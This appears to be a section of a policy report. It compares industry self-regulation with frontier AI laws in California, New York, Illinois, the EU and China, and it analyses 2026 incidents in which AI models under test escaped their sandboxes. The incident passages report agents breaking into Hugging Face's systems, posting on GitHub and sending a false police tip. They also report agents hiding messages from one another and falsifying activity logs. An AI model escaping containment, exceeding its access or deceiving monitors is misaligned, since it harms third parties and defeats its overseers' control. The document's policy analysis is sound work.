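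Peer pressure had limits even in the nuclear industry. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's leaders a scathing assessment of their management, and the top executives soon left. Rees argues that INPO's influence depended on the NRC, because companies knew that if they ignored their peers, the regulator might step in.

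| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | Not required at first | Regular visits to every plant | A few evaluators, on terms agreed with each company |
| Penalty for poor performance | Mostly peer pressure | Peer pressure and higher insurance costs | Mostly bad publicity |
| Regulator behind the scheme | Enforced pollution law, but not the codes | Could close a plant | No federal agency with a clear power to block unsafe models |
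| Competition between members | Considerable | Little, because most had local monopolies | Intense |
| Number of members | More than 100 | A few dozen | About five at the frontier |

Like the nuclear industry, frontier AI has only a few companies, which can watch each other closely and fear that one disaster could bring severe restrictions on them all. In most other respects, it is closer to the chemical industry. AI developers compete for the same customers, write their own standards and face no agreed penalty for falling short.

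Competition would make it especially hard to copy INPO for AI. An electricity company lost nothing by letting a neighbouring company's engineers watch its control room, because the two served different households. Anthropic would be unlikely to let OpenAI's staff watch a training run, and it already redacts METR's reports to keep information from rivals. An AI version would need inspectors who don't work for any of the developers, such as the staff of METR and Transluce.

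It would also need something like the nuclear insurer, which could charge companies more for a bad grade without waiting for an accident or a new law. Even if insurers cannot cover a catastrophe caused by AI, as Anthropic has warned investors, they could still price smaller risks such as data breaches and ask to see an evaluator's findings first. The NRC's role is harder to fill. If OpenAI's board committee ignores an unredacted warning from Transluce, the evaluators can publish whatever OpenAI has not redacted, but they have no regulator like the NRC to turn to.

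## What binding laws have added so far

American nuclear operators heeded their peers partly because a regulator could close their plants. Frontier developers now face some binding law too, but most of it is new. California's S.B. 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's law takes effect in stages over 2027 and 2028. Only the Californian and European rules could have applied when models under test got into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026.

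### One template in three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the template for other laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

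A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its protection of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's controls. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

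New York and Illinois copied most of this. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The table compares their laws with the EU's rules for the most capable models.

| | California (S.B. 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (S.B. 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Above 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the AI Office |
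| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Every provider of a covered model |
| What they publish | Framework; report on each model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to manage risk |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Optional, but disclosed | Optional, but disclosed | Yearly compliance audit | Outside evaluators for companies that sign the code, with exceptions |
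| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general | European Commission |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

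All three states set a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. CSIS listed the ordinary Illinois deadline as 15 days, but it is 72 hours in both the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and Latham & Watkins' comparison of the three laws in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Legislators weakened the penalties in both states. Late amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York made the same cut for first violations and reduced the maximum for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's penalty clause also applies only to large developers. A smaller company that trained a model above the compute threshold would have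 to report incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

New York's RAISE Act gives officials more power than California's law does. The new office can write rules, charge large developers for its costs, and fine them $1,000 a day for operating without a current registration. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also requires a large developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while a Californian framework need only describe how the company "approaches" it. But RAISE does not protect whistleblowers. California's law does, though it covers only employees whose job involves addressing the risk of critical incidents, and late amendments removed protection for contractors.

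Illinois added the yearly audit. The auditor must have experience working with frontier safety experts, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to do so on site and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy, so officials may know less than under the FRONTIER Act, which gives the government a verifier's full report on request. Like that bill's compliance auditor, the Illinois auditor does not judge whether the developer's framework is good enough.

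### What the promises already covered

Much of this was familiar to the companies, which had already committed in Seoul to publish a framework with risk thresholds. But none of the three state laws makes a general rule of their Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their own limits. The laws let a developer choose its own thresholds and decide what to do when a model reaches one, so on the most important question they require less than the companies had offered.

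The laws also include measures that no set of voluntary commitments had: a fixed deadline for developers to tell a public authority about an accident, regular summaries on internal use, legal protection for employees who report dangers, and a penalty for false statements. The California Legislature justified its act by finding that, although the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

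It is not always clear which developers must comply, because they rarely disclose how much compute they use and outsiders have to estimate it. CSIS noted that in May 2026, Epoch AI's estimates put only models from OpenAI and xAI above 10²⁶ operations. But Anthropic had published a compliance framework for S.B. 53 in December 2025, which suggests that it considered itself covered.

### The European Union's rules

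The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Code of Practice sets out these duties in more detail. A company that signs the code sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each covered model by the time it releases the model, but it does not have to wait for permission to release it.

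The four duties apply even to developers that don't sign. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, so it has to show that it complies in another way. The EU also counts more kinds of harm. Developers there must consider large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and a "serious incident" can be a major cybersecurity breach in which nobody is hurt.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the European market, as The Next Web reported that month. Its fines can be much larger than those of the US states. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million, while a single violation in California would cost it at most $1 million. It is less certain that the AI Office has enough technical staff to build such a case.

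### Approval before release in China

China shows what approval in advance looks like when a government runs it routinely. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. In practice that includes almost any chatbot. The process works roughly as follows:

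1. The company tests its service against a technical standard. The 2024 version called for a bank of at least 2,000 questions on 31 kinds of risk. In a sample of at least 1,000, nine answers in ten had to be acceptable. The service also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.
2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, with details of its training data and blocked keywords.
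3. Provincial officials review the file, may test the service themselves, and pass the case to the national regulator.
4. The regulator adds the service to a public list, and the company can launch it.

The Chinese word for this step means "filing", but it works like a licence because a company cannot lawfully launch without completing it. The regulator reported that 302 services had done so by the end of 2024. A government can therefore screen hundreds of products before launch, using numerical pass marks that companies know in advance. The pass marks also address overblocking, since a service fails if it refuses too many harmless questions.

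The gate tests for different dangers from the ones that worry Western supporters of licensing. The 31 risks mostly concern the content a service produces, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", then discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The pass marks do not measure whether a model can break into a network. Grading a thousand answers is much easier than building a test like Zero Energy, so China's experience is weak evidence that a government could judge frontier capabilities as routinely. It is better evidence for the fear that officials would use such a gate for political control.

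Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier under this system, so requiring approval before release has not stopped them from competing. It may have slowed them, but shortages of advanced chips make its effect hard to isolate. The measures exempt research and development that does not reach the public, so an accident during internal testing would fall outside the Chinese filing system too.

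### The testing incidents of 2026

Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known incident, was the first to disclose it. On 16 July, the company said that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and that it did not know who was responsible. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the break-in during a test of their hacking abilities. A day earlier, it had disclosed a separate case in which an unreleased model left its test environment and posted on the software site GitHub.

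OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was working with Hugging Face and had notified the maker of the software through which the models escaped. A week later it added that the models had used a few accounts on other services, whose owners it was notifying. The statement cites no legal duty and names no regulator. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

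The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that none of these incidents triggered California's law. Other cases came to light more slowly. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. One model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site in July. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported.

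**Why S.B. 53 did not apply.** At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local recounts. The act has four kinds of "critical safety incident", and the attack can be compared with each:

- *Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and the result is death or injury.* Nobody was hurt.
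- *A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.* That takes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The known damage was far smaller.
- *The developer loses control of a model, and the result is death or injury.* OpenAI did lose control, but again nobody was hurt.
- *A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.* This one is arguable.

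The fourth category excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. According to an outside investigation described by Mission Local, the agents also left one another hidden messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. If the test was not meant to provoke such deception, the exclusion may not apply. The remaining question would be whether the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, on which reasonable people could disagree.

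The official testified before the investigators published their findings in late August, so he may not have known about the falsified logs. The wider difficulty is that the developer first decides whether an incident qualifies for reporting, and if it decides the incident does not, it sends California no report to review.

According to the Assembly's analysis, late amendments narrowed some incident categories to cases of actual harm. New York and Illinois then adopted the same four categories. Their 72-hour deadline is much stricter than California's 15 days, but it doesn't apply to incidents outside those categories.

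Suppose the attack had been reportable everywhere and OpenAI had learned of its role on 16 July, when Hugging Face went public. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 19 July, the EU code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach on 21 July, and California's 15-day deadline on 31 July. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July would have been in time for the last two. But the company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If that activity was already a reportable incident, OpenAI would have been more than a month late even under California's deadline.

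Voluntary disclosure also puts the more open companies at a disadvantage. California's attorney general based part of his case against OpenAI on what the company had told outside investigators. KQED pointed out in July that other developers could have had such incidents without disclosing them, and Meta's disclosure soon afterwards confirmed this. Requiring all developers to disclose incidents would remove the advantage of keeping quiet.

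In August OpenAI asked California to extend S.B. 53 to models in training and testing. The extension would cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, such as the Hugging Face attack. It would probably not cover the GitHub post or the false police tip, because neither seems to have exposed confidential information, although both showed that a developer had lost track of its model. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, which left legislators little time to pass the change.

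State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both S.B. 53 and the vetoed S.B. 1047, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the attack. He is defending his own work, but S.B. 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, which might have shown that OpenAI's test environment was weak. The investigation of the attack could not replace those audits, because OpenAI let the investigators examine 18 days of activity and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or how well it had responded.

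### Does European law cover research tests?

European law looks better suited to these incidents because it can apply even when no one has died. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they test and contain their models.

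Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests. Article 2 exempts "research, testing or development activity" on models not yet on the market. The exemption was meant to let laboratories experiment without the paperwork required for products. The Hugging Face attack began in a laboratory test, and OpenAI describes one of the models involved as a research prototype that it never intended to release.

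The Commission has several possible answers. Another of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the exemption fits that model less well because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public that same month. The act also requires providers of the most capable models to reduce risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling and using it. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Finally, the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because the act uses the phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its models inside the laboratory.

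Timing is a further obstacle, because the duties already applied in July but the Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August. OpenAI could argue that it cannot be fined for the attack because it happened before that date, and the Commission could reply that a failure to report the attack continued afterward.

If the companies win this argument, a developer could run its most dangerous models internally for months with no duties under the act until it released one. The Commission would then need new legislation to cover internal use before release, the stage at which all the best-known incidents of 2026 began.

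### Thin documents and little visible enforcement

A company can also satisfy a transparency law without being very transparent. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with S.B. 53 through a "barebones" framework that describes its practices in cursory and general terms. California has no realistic way to demand as much detail as xAI's competitors provide. New York might do better, since its law calls for detail and its new office can write rules, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as the federal government could.

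There has been little visible enforcement of S.B. 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". When the attorney general sued OpenAI in November, he relied on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, even though S.B. 53 could have allowed much larger penalties. If 80 unreported incidents had each counted as one violation, the maximum penalty for a single defendant would have been $80 million, compared with $200,000 under the competition law. But S.B. 53's penalties would have applied only if the incidents met its definition.

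The attorney general may have another route under S.B. 53. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight, and failing to follow the framework is a violation even if the incident was not reportable. He could therefore ask whether OpenAI followed its own rules for containing the models. OpenAI wrote those rules, so his case would depend on how specific it made them.

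The Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly figures on the critical incidents it has reviewed, starting in January 2027. If officials don't change their reading of the law, the first report could include none of the breakouts that companies disclosed in 2026.

### What changes when a promise becomes law

The main argument for these laws is that a large developer now risks a penalty if it drops its framework altogether. This matters because companies have been backing away from their voluntary commitments. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger levels.

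However, S.B. 53 would not have prevented those retreats. A developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic had also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the compliance framework it published for the state, so its commitment to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, was still voluntary. Other companies can also keep their more ambitious commitments out of the legal document. The law requires developers to have a framework and publish changes to it, but lets them decide what it contains.

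While a framework is in force, though, breaking it has legal consequences. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating S.B. 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that also had a high degree of autonomy. Companies had answered similar complaints about the White House commitments by reinterpreting them, and the disputes usually went no further. Under S.B. 53, the attorney general can take such a dispute to court, which gives companies reason to write clearer frameworks and to promise less in them.

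The ban on false statements covers more than the framework. A frontier developer may not make a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk, anywhere, including in voluntary policies, blog posts and interviews. If a company announced that only a few employees could access its model weights when hundreds could, the attorney general could seek a penalty without showing that any customer lost money. The ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so an honest mistake or a sincere promise that the company later abandons would usually be safe.

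A company could avoid breaking this rule by saying nothing, but the law requires it to say something about each of the ten topics. Employees who manage the risk of critical incidents can also take evidence of a violation, such as a false account, to the attorney general, and the law bars developers from punishing them for it. By contrast, the outside researchers who scored the White House commitments had only public documents to work from.

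Finally, extending an existing law is easier than passing a new one. California already has a channel for incident reports, a list of covered companies' duties and an official who can sue. To cover the breakouts of 2026, legislators would mainly have to change the law's definition of an incident. Governor Newsom's office has defended S.B. 53 as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats", but the act's yearly review covers only the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. New York may act sooner, because its new office can impose additional reporting requirements by regulation. From January 2027, it could try to make developers report test incidents without waiting for the legislature.
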